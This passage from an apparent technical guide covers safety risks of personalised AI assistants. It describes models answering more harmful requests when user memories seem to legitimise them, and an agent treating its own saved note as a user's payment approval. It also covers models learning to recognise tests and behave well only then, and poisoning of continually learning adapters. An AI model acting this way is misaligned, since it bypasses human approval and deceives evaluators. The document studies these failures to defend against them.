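Memories can also weaken refusals. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, use the term "intent legitimation" for cases where true, harmless facts about a user make a harmful request look legitimate. In their example, the assistant refuses a dangerous question about fire when it knows nothing about the user, but answers the same question after reading memories of hiking trips, because it takes the question to be about campfires.

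Bayes' rule shows why such a mistake is tempting. For a request $x$ and a memory $m$,

$$\frac{P(\text{harmless} \mid x, m)}{P(\text{harmful} \mid x, m)} = \frac{P(\text{harmless} \mid x)}{P(\text{harmful} \mid x)} \times \frac{P(m \mid \text{harmless}, x)}{P(m \mid \text{harmful}, x)}$$

Suppose four in five people who send a certain request mean harm. If hikers are four times as common among the harmless senders as among the harmful ones, learning that the user hikes raises the chance of a harmless purpose from one in five to one in two. This reasoning is sensible for an ambiguous question, but some instructions are too dangerous to give to anyone, whatever the user's likely purpose.

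Guo and colleagues built PS-Bench to measure the effect. They took harmful requests in eight categories from existing safety tests and gave them to five models, with and without memories of ten users' everyday conversations. Five memory systems each supplied three memories per request. An automatic judge then decided whether the model had given harmful help:

| Share of harmful requests answered | No memory | Lowest with memory | Highest with memory |
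|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5% | 29.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8% | 29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9% | 24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4% | 30.9% |

Harmful compliance rose in all 25 combinations of model and memory system. The relative increase ranged from 15.8% (3.7 percentage points) for GPT-4o-mini with Mem0 to 243.7% (21.9 points) for DeepSeek-V3.2 with LDAgent. The latter percentage is so large partly because DeepSeek started from a low rate, but the model still answered more than three times as many harmful requests.

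To test what kind of memory mattered, Guo and colleagues added harmless conversations on a single theme, such as money worries or loneliness. Compliance rose mainly for harmful requests on a matching subject and stayed level or fell for many others. This supports intent legitimation over the alternative that the extra text alone distracted the models from their safety training. In Qwen3-8B, memories also moved the internal representations of harmful requests closer to those of harmless ones.

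Another test rephrased the harmful requests to fit each user's life. Without memory, Qwen3-235B answered about as many of the rephrased requests as the originals, but with memory it answered far more. The increase was largest for a user who had lost close friends and relatives and relied on the assistant for emotional support.

### When knowing the user makes answers safer

Information about the user can also prevent harm. *Personalized Safety in LLMs* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared answers to people in difficult situations with and without details of their circumstances. The paper covers 14,000 scenarios in seven sensitive domains, and the added details raised safety scores by 43.2%. Luo and colleagues cite this result as evidence against judging safety the same way for every user.

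Some requests are risky only for certain people. An order for beer is routine for most adults but dangerous for someone with alcohol use disorder. In *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?*, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 18 older models a user profile with each such request. On average, the models refused only 18.6% of the requests that were unsafe for that user. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, refusing 63.8%, but it also refused 30.5% of the requests that were safe for the user.

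These benefits are compatible with the PS-Bench results. PS-Bench uses requests that the assistant should refuse from anyone, so knowing more about the user can't justify answering them. In the other two studies, the right answer depends on the user, and an assistant that knows nothing about that user may miss the danger.

The same remembered fact can make an assistant more careful with one request and less careful with another. Depression was one of the themes in the added PS-Bench conversations, and self-harm was one of the request categories. A note that a user has been depressed should make the assistant more careful with a question about medication. The same note could also make a dangerous request seem like an understandable part of the user's life, and deleting it would remove both effects.

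A company can keep most of the benefit by letting memory add caution but never remove a restriction. If $A(x, m)$ is the set of actions the assistant may take on request $x$ with memory $m$, the rule is

$$A(x, m) \subseteq A(x, \varnothing)$$

where $\varnothing$ means no memory. A memory may then change the tone of an answer, add a warning or rule out an action, but it cannot permit anything new. This has a cost, since a nurse could not get more detailed drug information just because the assistant remembers her job. If a role should unlock something, the software should look it up in the staff directory.

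### From a remark to a payment

The rule matters most for agents, which can act on what they remember. As described earlier, Xu and colleagues found that ordinary conversations with the agent OpenClaw could loosen its saved approval habits. They repeated the test with 50 conversations that began with messages from real chatbot users. Scores were lower than for fully invented conversations, but the agent still saved some risky changes on all four models.

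Their Harm Score rates each changed file from 0 to 3 for looser authorisation ($h_A$), wider tool use ($h_T$) and more unsupervised action ($h_U$). It averages the three ratings and multiplies the result by a weight $W$, which is 3 for the most influential files:

$$\text{score} = W \cdot \frac{h_A + h_T + h_U}{3}$$

Suppose Charlie asks the assistant on Monday to pay an 800-euro invoice and adds that it needn't ask twice. The assistant saves the note "I approve payments quickly" in his name, which leaves out the amount, the supplier and the date. If the note goes into the long-term memory file and gets ratings of 2, 0 and 1, its score is $3 \times (2 + 0 + 1)/3 = 3$, about three-quarters of the lowest average for a whole ordinary conversation.

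On Thursday, Alice submits a payment of 6,200 euros, and Charlie is the second approver. The assistant could use the note to keep its message to him short, or to predict that he will probably agree. It must not treat the note as his approval of this payment.

The payment service enforces the two-approver rule, but it can only check the approvals it receives. If the assistant works under Charlie's login and has access to the approval function, the service will record two valid approvers even though Charlie never saw the payment. The company therefore has to keep that function out of the assistant's tools and make Charlie confirm in the payment service himself.

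Even a very accurate prediction would not be good enough. Suppose Charlie reviews 200 large payments a year and rejects four. An assistant that always assumed he approved would be right 98% of the time, but it would let through all four payments he would have rejected.

Permission also has to come from someone entitled to give it, apply to a particular action and remain revocable. Charlie's note doesn't identify a payment or set a limit. The assistant also wrote the note itself, so accepting it as permission would let the assistant authorise its own actions.

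The note could weaken the check even if Charlie presses the button himself. An assistant with a note that he likes speed might not mention that the supplier's bank details have changed. The payment service should therefore show him the amount, the recipient and any recent changes without passing them through the assistant.

### Limiting what the assistant saves

The company can prevent many of these problems by deciding in advance which notes the assistant may save:

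| Possible note | Decision |
|---|---|
| Bob wants the code first | Save it and show him the entry |
| Alice opens letters with a short greeting | Save it after she confirms it |
| Dana has a medical appointment | Do not save it unless she asks |
| Charlie approves payments quickly | Reject it, because it concerns approvals |
| A supplier's invoice gives new bank details | Reject it, because it came from an outside document |

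Software can reject any entry that comes from an invoice if the source is known, but recognising a note about approvals usually requires a model. Xu and colleagues' defence, StateGuard, uses other models to inspect every change to the agent's saved files and undo the risky ones. With three auditing models voting, average Harm Scores fell from 4.35–6.42 to 0.03–0.14, at a cost of less than half a US cent per conversation. The auditors checked for the same three kinds of change that the score measures, so an independent test might show a smaller improvement.

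StateGuard also makes the assistant much less useful. The three auditors missed only 4 to 5% of risky changes but undid 49 to 61% of harmless ones. Xu and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm suspicious changes instead of undoing them. This works for Alice's greeting, but Charlie might confirm a note that lets him skip a check. The company should reject notes about approvals even if the user wants to keep them.

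Dash and colleagues tried to stop sensitive memories earlier by rewriting the user's message. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a general question about strategies for quitting. More than 94% of the rewritten messages no longer linked the user to the sensitive fact, but their average similarity to the originals was only 0.38 to 0.59, depending on the model and method, on a scale where 1 is identical in meaning. Rewriting can also remove details of the user's situation that would have made the answer safer.

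The assistant can instead ask for such facts when it needs them. Wu and colleagues tested a method called RAISE, which chooses what to ask and delays answering until it has enough information. It raised safety scores by 31.6% while asking an average of 2.7 questions per user. The assistant need not save the user's replies to long-term memory, so Dana could mention a health condition once without it appearing in the assistant's context next month.

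### Labelling each memory with its source

A source label should record who supplied the information, when and in which conversation they did so, and whether they stated it or the assistant inferred it. Charlie's entry could then quote his remark about the 800-euro invoice, so that anyone reading the entry would see how little the remark covers. The ratings by Dash and colleagues suggest such labels would often be useful, since 23% of ChatGPT's entries were inferences or had weaker support.

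The software has to store these labels separately from the text the model writes. Otherwise, the assistant could label its own guess as Charlie's statement, or an invoice could contain a false label naming him as the source. With reliable labels, ordinary code can leave inferred entries out of payment tasks. A preference doesn't give the assistant permission to act, even when it is correctly labelled as Charlie's own statement.

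### Limiting what the software loads

The company could also sort memories by subject and load only those that fit the current task. This would keep Dana's medical appointments out of a conversation about code. It would help less with intent legitimation, which is strongest when the memory and the request share a subject. A payment task would load the notes about payments that might make skipping a check seem justified, so the limits on which memories the assistant saves are still necessary.

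Pulipaka and colleagues measured two ways of loading fewer memories, and other researchers tested instructions that change how the model uses them:

| Defence | Failures with and without it | Effect on usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Load only memories above 60% similarity to the question (Pulipaka and colleagues) | Cross-subject failures fell from 50% to 0%, sycophancy from 88% to 14% | Failures on questions that needed memory rose from 20% to 97% |
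| Let another model choose the memories (Pulipaka and colleagues) | Cross-subject failures fell from 50% to 31%, sycophancy hardly changed | Failures on questions that needed memory rose from 19% to 27% |
| Warn the model about legitimising memories, with MemOS (Guo and colleagues) | Harmful compliance fell from 28.7% to 19.6% | Recall score rose from 44.2 to 44.9 |
| The same warning, with A-Mem (Guo and colleagues) | Harmful compliance fell from 29.7% to 24.1% | Recall score fell from 30.0 to 24.4 |

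The 60% threshold works mainly by switching memory off. A company would have to use its own data to look for a lower threshold. Similarity is also a poor guide to relevance. In OP-Bench, questions that only appeared to concern the user's interests retrieved very similar memories, which misled the models.

### Telling the model how to use memories

In PersistBench, instructing the model to ignore memories unless it needed them reduced failures but also suppressed useful personalisation. A better balance came from an automatically optimised instruction, which told the model to separate relevant memories from irrelevant ones and never to treat the user's opinions as facts.

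Users may not miss extra personalisation. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study in which 87 people compared answers to their own ChatGPT questions, generated with and without the memories stored about them. Under an ordinary instruction, they preferred the answer with memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without it in 41.9%. When the instruction pushed the model to personalise as much as possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. Under a restrictive instruction, they preferred the answer with memory slightly more often, 43.3% to 40.6%. The researchers had chosen pairs in which memory made a large difference, so everyday answers would probably show weaker preferences.

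Instructions are better at preventing needless personal references than sycophancy. A model can stop mentioning a user's preference while the preference still shapes its answer. Wang and colleagues told models to consider whether they needed the user's profile and memories before answering. Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant details rose from 15.6 to 91.0. But GPT-5.4-mini's score for resisting sycophancy rose only from 20.3 to 48.0, compared with 99.5 when it had no personal information. Its answers included 45.4% of the useful suggestions with the instruction, compared with 86.5% without personal information.

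The warning that Guo and colleagues tested is more specific. Before the model answers, the agent looks for memories that might excuse the request and adds a reminder not to use them that way. With MemOS, GPT-4o-mini's rate of harmful compliance fell below the 23.1% measured without any memory, so the reminder may have made the model more cautious in general. The recall score doesn't measure whether the model also began refusing harmless requests. An operator should test for both before adopting the warning. Even in the best result, the model answered almost a fifth of the harmful requests, so the warning can't protect payments.

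### Review and deletion by the user

The 65 ChatGPT users with saved memories had about 32 entries each on average, which a person can read in a few minutes. Because the assistant writes most entries without being asked, the software should show each new one as it appears and let the user correct or delete it. Users are well placed to notice when the assistant has misunderstood them, but they are less likely to notice that a true statement about their habits could weaken a company rule, so an administrator should check for entries about approvals and tools. This check need not expose the employee's other memories.

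If the original conversation remains available, the assistant could write the same note again even after the software has removed the entry and every summary made from it. The company can prevent this by also deleting the relevant passage of the conversation, or by keeping a short list of subjects that the assistant may not save for that user. Dana may prefer the first option, because an instruction such as "do not save information about medical leave" would itself reveal something about her health.

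## Letting a deployed model go on learning

When the assistant saves a note about Bob, its weights stay the same. Alice's adapter also stays fixed between training runs, so the version that passed the company's tests is the one she uses. Test-time learning ends this separation by training the adapter while people use it. If $q_t$ is the user's message at turn $t$ and $U$ is the update procedure, then

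$$\phi_t = U(\phi_{t-1}, q_t)$$

Each message is now both a request and training data. The assistant answers $q_t$ with the old adapter $\phi_{t-1}$ and then trains on $q_t$, and the new adapter answers the next message. A simple choice for $U$ is one step of gradient descent that makes the message itself easier to predict:

$$U(\phi, q) = \phi - \eta\,\nabla_\phi \mathcal{L}(q; \phi)$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the model's average prediction loss on the message's tokens, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The step doesn't depend on whether the message was true or whether its sender had the authority to say it. Test-time learning would store Charlie's remark that the assistant needn't ask twice as small changes across the adapter, instead of as a note that he can read and delete. Every later version would build on those changes.

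In *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested four open models on the same messages with and without updates enabled. Enabling updates raised unsafe compliance by 13 percentage points on average. They also found that screening messages before training flagged every harmful session, while a check on one model's updated weights missed all the successful ones.

### One session, one user or everyone

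The harm a bad update can do depends on how long the software keeps it and who else uses the result:

| Updates kept for | What the assistant can learn | What a bad update can affect |
|---|---|---|
| One session | The subject of a long conversation | The rest of that conversation |
| One user | Habits that last for months | All that user's later conversations |
| Everyone | Corrections that help the whole company | Every employee's conversations |

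Sharing updates with everyone also conflicts with Bhatt and colleagues' access rule, which lets people use a model only if they may read everything it was trained on. Only Alice may read her messages to the assistant and only Bob may read his, so nobody may use a shared adapter trained on both. The company could still share updates trained on text that all four employees may read, such as corrections to answers about the staff handbook.

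A separate adapter for each user avoids this problem at first. But if Alice pastes pay figures into a conversation in March and leaves the personnel department in May, her adapter may still contain the figures.

### Training on its own output

If the assistant drafts Alice's letters and then trains on the letters she sends, it is partly learning from its own writing. In *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*, Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026) tested an extreme version of this, in which a model wrote a long text and trained on each chunk before writing the next. After about 128,000 tokens, they measured how well it predicted passages from human-written books, compared with a copy that discarded the updates from its own text.

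Keeping the updates made predictions worse by 3.01 nats per token for the smallest of three models, 6.00 for the middle one and 0.40 for the largest, which has about three billion parameters. A difference of 3.01 nats means the model assigns the actual next token about one-twentieth of the probability. The two versions performed similarly early on, so a short trial could easily miss the problem.

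Most of the harm came from the loop, in which each update changes the text that the next update learns from, rather than from training on model-written text in itself. When a frozen copy of the model wrote the training text instead, over 98% of the damage disappeared in the two smaller models, although the learner still trained on every chunk.

Human-written text can interrupt the loop. Replacing 21 of the 105 generated chunks with evenly spaced real text left about 7% of the harm. Using 33 real chunks left about 6% when they were evenly spaced, but about 60% when they came in bursts. Alice's edits might help in the same way, so the company should train on letters she wrote or substantially changed and leave out drafts she sent untouched.

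### Learning from only some of the data

Human messages contain noise too. Bob may ask for answers in French for a week because of one customer. Kim and Kim (2026), in *SPRInG*, update each user's adapter in batches and train on only the 30% of new interactions with the highest scores:

$$S(q, a) = -\log\frac{p_{\text{adapter}}(a \mid q)}{p_{\text{base}}(a \mid q)} + \alpha \log p_{\text{base}}(a \mid q)$$

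Here $q$ is a request, $a$ is the text the user actually wrote in response to it, and each log probability is an average per token. The fraction is large when the adapter has already learned the user's habit, which lowers the score. The last term lowers the score of garbled text, because the base model finds such text improbable. With $\alpha = 1$, as in the experiments, three of Alice's letters might score as follows:

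| Letter | $\log p_{\text{base}}$ | $\log p_{\text{adapter}}$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| In her usual style | −2.0 | −1.4 | −2.6 |
| In a new style | −2.0 | −2.2 | −1.8 |
| Garbled by a faulty scan | −5.0 | −5.3 | −4.7 |

The letter in the new style scores highest, so the software trains on it first.

Kim and Kim tested this by having the model write paper abstracts for 100 researchers and measuring word overlap with the real abstracts. The model scored 0.324 when trained on the top 30% of the data, 0.312 on a random 30%, and 0.300 on all of it. Since the random sample also beat the full data, part of the gain probably came from training less. For product reviews, the three scores were almost the same, at 0.313, 0.312 and 0.309.

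The score measures novelty and fluency, so it does not protect the company's rules. A clearly written message claiming that large payments no longer need a second approver could rank near the top. Kim and Kim warn about preference poisoning, in which someone deliberately feeds the system misleading preferences, and recommend adding safety filters.

### Forgetting after several updates

A series of updates can also undo what an adapter learned earlier. In *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026) trained a single adapter on three tasks in turn: classifying central bank statements, answering science questions and doing arithmetic. They did this with each of three models of about a billion parameters, using 500 examples per task.

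By the end, Gemma scored an average of 19 points lower on the two earlier tasks than it had just after learning them. Llama scored 5 points lower, and Qwen scored 3 points higher. Training on a task can also fail to teach it. All three models were worse at arithmetic after the arithmetic training than just before it. Gemma finished at 13.6%, compared with 37.1% for its base model, and Llama also finished below its base model. These are small models with fixed training settings, so larger models may forget less.

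Paula and colleagues also measured how far each saved version had moved from the base model, using KL divergence on a fixed set of questions held out of training. Across 18 saved versions, accuracy tended to fall as divergence rose (correlation −0.68). For the versions trained in the reverse order, the correlation was only −0.29. A sudden rise in divergence is a good reason to investigate an adapter, but these results don't establish how much divergence is safe.

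### Tests that go out of date

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) sets out the main objection to learning during use. A safety test covers only one set of weights. Developers normally freeze the weights before testing, so users get the model that the testers examined. If the weights change with use, the test results gradually become less applicable to the model people are using.

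This can happen without an attack. Suppose users often object when the model refuses a request, and most of them have a legitimate purpose. A model trained on user satisfaction may learn to give way whenever someone objects. Bob's complaints about confirmation requests would push the company's assistant toward the same behaviour.

More frequent testing helps, but if the model also trains on the test conversations, it may learn to recognise tests and behave well only during them. The operator should therefore keep all test conversations out of the training data.

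The Initiative suggests limiting how far a model may drift before someone tests it again, logging what the model learns, and keeping safety behaviour and new learning in separate components. It acknowledges that none of these is fully developed. Paula and colleagues found that the same amount of drift can accompany quite different losses of accuracy, which is a problem for drift limits.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the third post in a 2026 sequence on the forum LessWrong, argues that the risks are much greater when updates are unreadable and can move the model arbitrarily far from the tested version. Memories saved as text stay readable, but they also make testing harder, because testers can't easily reproduce months of real memories before release. The post also describes possible benefits, such as quickly correcting a newly discovered failure by retraining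 the deployed model.

Learning during use also makes it less clear who is responsible for a model's behaviour. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) describes a hypothetical insurance agent whose ordinary work unintentionally teaches a model to discriminate. The agent caused the change, but the developer knows far more about how to prevent it. A company that trains an adapter on its employees' messages should at least record who approved each new version.

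### How far removable adapters help

One reply to the objection is to freeze the base model and put everything it learns into an adapter that the operator can remove. Konduru (2026), in *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation*, measures how fully such a removal restores the original behaviour:

$$\text{recoverability} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{KL}(f_0 \,\|\, f_{\text{restored}})}{\mathrm{KL}(f_0 \,\|\, f_{\text{adapted}})}$$

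Here $f_0$ is the original model. If training moves the model by 0.5 and a difference of 0.1 remains after the attempted repair, recoverability is 0.8. Removing an adapter gives a recoverability of 1, within numerical precision, because the base weights never changed. If training overwrites the shared weights, the operator needs a saved copy of the original weights to guarantee the same result.

The reply is correct about the base model, but while the adapter is loaded, it can still weaken refusals and obedience to the system prompt, as one-off fine-tuning can. Removing Alice's adapter also removes everything useful it has learned. The company can return to last week's adapter only if it kept a copy, just as with overwritten weights. Weekly copies of a 35-megabyte adapter take up only about 1.8 gigabytes a year.

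### What providers do now

No large provider is publicly known to update separate weights for each user of a general-purpose assistant during conversations. Wilf-Townsend wrote in December 2025 that no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gave a similar account in January 2026. The Initiative also noted that providers disclose little about how often their models change, so outsiders can't entirely rule out such updates.

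The best-known personalisation features store notes about users rather than changing the model's weights. Hornstein, in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*, describes ChatGPT remembering details about its users and Anthropic's Claude Code taking notes on their preferences and feedback. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, updates the weights of its Tab model several times a day, according to Wilf-Townsend, but these updates are product-wide and do not give each programmer a separate model.

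Some companies are adding an organisation's knowledge to a model's weights. Radical Ventures, an investor in the AI company Writer, says that Writer's "self-evolving models" periodically add recent insights to their weights. Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* describes a similar aim at Engram, a startup with the same name as the lookup-table design discussed earlier. AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure* listed Engram's Microsoft 365 work as a pilot in August 2026. These products are for teams and companies, so the access rule matters for them too.

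Many companies may not need to keep training a deployed model. *When Memories Get Good*, another LessWrong post, argues that context and saved memories can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. For the four employees, as before, only Alice's letter style might need weight updates.

### Updating in batches

If the company does want Alice's adapter to keep learning, it can collect her letters during the week and train on them afterwards:

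1. Save each text with its author, date and permitted readers, but don't train on it yet.
2. Screen the texts. Remove harmful requests, remarks about approvals or tools, pay data, passages from outside documents and the assistant's unedited drafts.
3. Train a candidate on the remaining texts, starting from a copy of the last approved adapter. Alice continues to use the approved one.
4. Keep the approved adapter unchanged, together with a list of everything it was trained on.
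5. Compare the candidate with the approved adapter, using the tests that the company runs before any release.
6. Promote the candidate if it passes. Otherwise discard it and keep the approved adapter in service.

Batches make screening easier. The LessWrong post on safety and alignment points out that harmful examples are harder to detect when someone feeds them to a continually learning model one at a time than when they are in a complete dataset. Batches also make testing useful again, because Alice uses exactly the version that passed.

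Luo, Li and Ghanem's results support comparing versions before promoting one. Their method, Settlement, keeps an update only if the model then predicts separate human-written text at least as well as before. In the smallest model, it kept 22 of 936 updates from generated text and 89 of 113 from human-written text, and it prevented nearly all the damage from self-training. They also found that updates that looked safe separately could do harm together, so the company should test the whole candidate adapter. It should also test whether the assistant follows the payment rules, because predicting text well doesn't show that it does.

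The company should also compare each candidate with the first adapter it approved. Suppose that adapter followed a rule 99% of the time, and each weekly update is allowed to score up to half a percentage point lower than the one before. After 20 weeks, the rate could fall to 89% even though every update passed. A fixed minimum would prevent this gradual decline.

### What rollback cannot undo

Rolling back means loading an earlier approved adapter, which is quick if the company has kept it, but finding the right version can take longer. Since $\phi_t$ depends on $\phi_{t-1}$, a bad text from March can affect every adapter trained since. If the company discovers the problem in May, it has to return to the February version and repeat the later updates without that text. It also has to remove the text from the queue, or the next batch could teach the adapter the same thing again.

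Some of the damage may be outside the adapter, in bad notes the assistant saved or in poor answers that are still in an open conversation. In one experiment by Luo, Li and Ghanem, reading degraded text worsened predictions by 1.6 nats per token, without any training on it. The company therefore has to clear the affected memories and start new conversations after restoring the adapter.

Rollback also can't recall a letter or reverse a payment. If a shared adapter has revealed Dana's salary to Bob, he will still know it after the company withdraws the adapter. The server logs should record who used the faulty version and what it answered, so that the company can tell Dana what happened and correct any payments or letters based on those answers.

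## Testing a personalised system before and after release

Rolling back Alice's adapter fixes a failure only if the adapter caused it. A bad answer can also come from a saved memory, from the memory and the adapter together, or from a base model that never followed the rule reliably. The company can tell these causes apart by running the same requests with and without each kind of personalisation.

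### The four-condition test

Suppose the system prompt tells the assistant not to promise a supplier a payment date until the second approver has agreed. This rule has to remain a request, because a promise can take too many forms for simple software to recognise. Alice's adapter learned from letters that often named a date, and her saved memory includes a note that she likes definite answers. The company writes test requests for supplier letters in which the approval is still missing, and runs every request in four conditions. The violation rates here are invented:

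| Violation rate | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Without the adapter | 2% | 5% |
| With the adapter | 6% | 15% |

On its own, the memory adds 3 percentage points and the adapter adds 4. If these effects simply added up, the rate with both would be 2 + 3 + 4 = 9%. The combination therefore adds 6 points beyond the separate effects:

$$v_{\text{both}} - v_{\text{memory}} - v_{\text{adapter}} + v_{\text{neither}} = 15 - 5 - 6 + 2 = 6$$

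Total erosion is 13 points. A company that tested the adapter only with an empty memory, and the memory only without the adapter, would have missed almost half of it.

The extra 6 points do not prove that the memory and the adapter interact. The memory multiplies the original rate by 2.5 and the adapter multiplies it by 3, and 2% × 2.5 × 3 is exactly 15%. Each may simply be scaling up a weakness that the base model already had. Percentage points are still the better measure for a release decision, because they give the number of additional bad letters per hundred.

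Based on these results, deleting the note would reduce the rate to 6%, and unloading the adapter would reduce it to 5%. If the company tolerates only 3%, neither repair is enough, so it might delete the note and also retrain the adapter on letters without dates. If the rate had been 15% in all four conditions, the company would have to look for the cause in the system prompt or the base model instead.

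Few published tests cover such combinations. Luo and colleagues conclude in their survey that researchers analyse personalisation techniques "in isolation rather than in composition". Only two of the 23 personalisation benchmarks they list focus on risk. One, PS-Bench, compares answers with and without memory but does not add personal adapters. Luo and colleagues also note that evaluations often measure personalisation and safety separately, using fixed profiles or short conversations.

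Testers can do the same calculation for usefulness. In the film-tag test by Tan and colleagues, the adapter and one retrieved item together improved accuracy by 8.3 points less than the sum of their separate gains. A company that combines two kinds of personalisation could therefore see the full increase in broken rules from both but get little more than the benefit of one.

### Keeping the comparison fair

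Only the adapter and the memory should vary across the four conditions. Everything else should stay the same, including the retrieved documents, the user's permissions and the sampling settings. Guo and colleagues fixed the number of retrieved memories at three to keep very long contexts from distorting their results. The company should also test with a frozen copy of Alice's memory and switch off saving, so that earlier test requests don't change the answers to later ones.

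A control adapter can show whether harmful behaviour comes from Alice's letters or from the training process itself. Fraser and colleagues trained a small Llama model on its own answers to a set of harmless questions, and compared it with versions trained on human-written answers to the same questions. The version trained on its own answers was much less harmful than the others, which suggests that the new content caused most of the harm. The company could train its control adapter on the base model's drafts of Alice's letters.

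### What to test

Each test of a rule needs a partner that measures usefulness, because an assistant that refuses everything would pass every safety test.

| Test | Example | Failure | Paired measure of usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure to an uncleared user | Bob asks what Dana earns | The answer reveals something from the pay file | Alice asks the same question and gets the right figure |
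| Forbidden actions | Alice asks for an immediate payment of 6,000 euros | The assistant tries to pay without a second approval | A payment of 4,000 euros goes through |
| Out-of-scope requests | Charlie asks for advice about his divorce | The assistant gives legal advice | It correctly explains the company's parental leave |
| General refusals | A standard set of harmful requests | The assistant gives harmful help | It still completes ordinary work tasks |
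| Needless refusals | Dana asks how to kill a frozen process | The assistant refuses | The instructions work |

For the disclosure test, the company can put an unusual invented salary into a test copy of the pay file. If the figure appears in Bob's answer, it almost certainly came from the file. The difference between Alice's and Bob's results is the access advantage described earlier. Even if the test shows no leak, the company has to check which documents and adapters the software loaded.

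Testers should count the forbidden payments the assistant attempts as well as those that go through. The payment service may block every attempt, so counting only completed payments would miss that the assistant is trying to skip approval more often.

Refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests are easier to interpret together. *DataShield* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on harmless data still recognise harmful requests but have become more compliant overall. If both rates fall after training, greater general compliance is a likely explanation. If the model refuses fewer harmful requests but more harmless ones, it has probably become worse at telling them apart.

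An adapter also needs a memorisation test. Kim and Kim split each user's data into a training part and a part the adapter never sees, then compare its performance on the two. A consistently higher score on the training part is a sign of memorisation, especially if the gap grows with each update. For example, the test can help show whether Alice's adapter imitates her style equally well on unseen letters or does well only where it can repeat old ones.

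Most companies will use another language model to grade the answers. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government evaluators, recommends using the same graders and scoring criteria throughout a comparison and checking a representative sample against human judgements. It covers tests of ability and excludes refusal tests, but its advice applies just as well here. A grader that wrongly marks 2% of good letters as violations could account for the whole 2% in the first cell of the example.

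### How many requests

A test without violations doesn't show that the violation rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of no violation in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit for $p$:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If no failures occur in n independent trials, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is about 1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reporting operations without complications.

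At a million relevant requests a month, a rate of 1% would mean 10,000 violations. The test can't rule out that many, although it doesn't predict them. If the rule applies to only one request in 50, the limit is 200 a month. To lower the limit for the full million to 100, the company would need about 30,000 trials without a violation.

The result also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies failure probability by the number of requests in the same way, and repeats the calculation with three definitions of failure. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, the second also counts other non-refusals, and the broadest also counts gibberish. The company has to choose its definition before it sees the results.

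Small tests provide very little evidence about rare failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two possible failure rates, 0.1% and 0.05%. A clean result on 520 prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, so someone who thought the two equally likely would still give the higher one a 43% chance. More skilled testing can help. If an attack method succeeded against 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of safe ones, one failed attack would provide as much evidence that a model is safe as about 4,400 ordinary prompts without a failure would provide for the lower rate over the higher one. But a company rarely knows how well its testers can distinguish safe models from unsafe ones.

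The calculation requires independent trials that resemble real use. Thirty rewordings of each of ten requests are not 300 independent trials, because the assistant may treat all the rewordings alike. Testing each request only once can also mislead, because answers vary between runs. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), one run per prompt on Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the majority verdict of 20 runs for 92.5% of prompts, and three runs raised this to 95%. But a majority verdict is too lenient for a security boundary, because a request that breaks the rule in 4 of 20 runs would count as safe.

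Comparing conditions takes more data than testing one. The 95% interval for the 6-point combined effect in the example runs from about 0 to 12 points with 300 independent requests per condition, and from about 3 to 9 with 1,000. Using the same requests in all four conditions usually narrows the interval further, because some requests are harder than others in every condition.

*PresenceBench* (2026) shows that a small comparison can leave a safety question unsettled. Human raters found 6 safety failures in 72 answers when the model adapted to the user's state and 1 in 72 when it did not, a difference of 6.9 percentage points with an interval from −0.6 to +15.7. Because that range includes both no harm and a serious problem, a company that got this result should collect more data before deciding.

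### A release test

Testing many candidates makes it more likely that a faulty one passes by chance. An adapter that breaks a rule 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a violation. If the company tests ten such adapters, the chance that at least one does so is about 40%.

*READY or Not* (2026) avoids this problem in a release test for enterprise agents. It uses one set of cases to choose the score above which an agent may act without human review, then freezes that threshold and applies it to 375 new cases. The final figure is a 95% lower bound on the agent's success rate in the cases it handled alone. For Alice's adapter, a similar procedure would be:

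1. Set a maximum violation rate for each rule and a minimum score for each measure of usefulness.
2. Use one set of requests to choose between candidate adapters.
3. Freeze the chosen adapter, a copy of the memory, the system prompt and the grader.
4. Run new requests in all four conditions.
5. Have a person read every reported violation and a random sample of the passes.
6. Release the adapter only if the upper bound for each violation rate is below its maximum.

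If the maximum allowed violation rate is 1%, 299 trials without a violation are just enough for the adapter to pass. One violation in 300 trials raises the upper bound on the rate to about 1.6%, so the adapter fails. The company shouldn't repeat the test until the adapter passes. It can fix the problem and retest it on new requests, or plan a larger test from the start that allows for an occasional violation.

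### Why repeated evaluations disagree

Fine-tuning can make the measurements less reliable. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two models, with one and seven billion parameters, on two harmless instruction datasets. They trained each combination five times with different random seeds, which affect details such as the order of the examples. They tested saved versions of the models with 440 unsafe requests.

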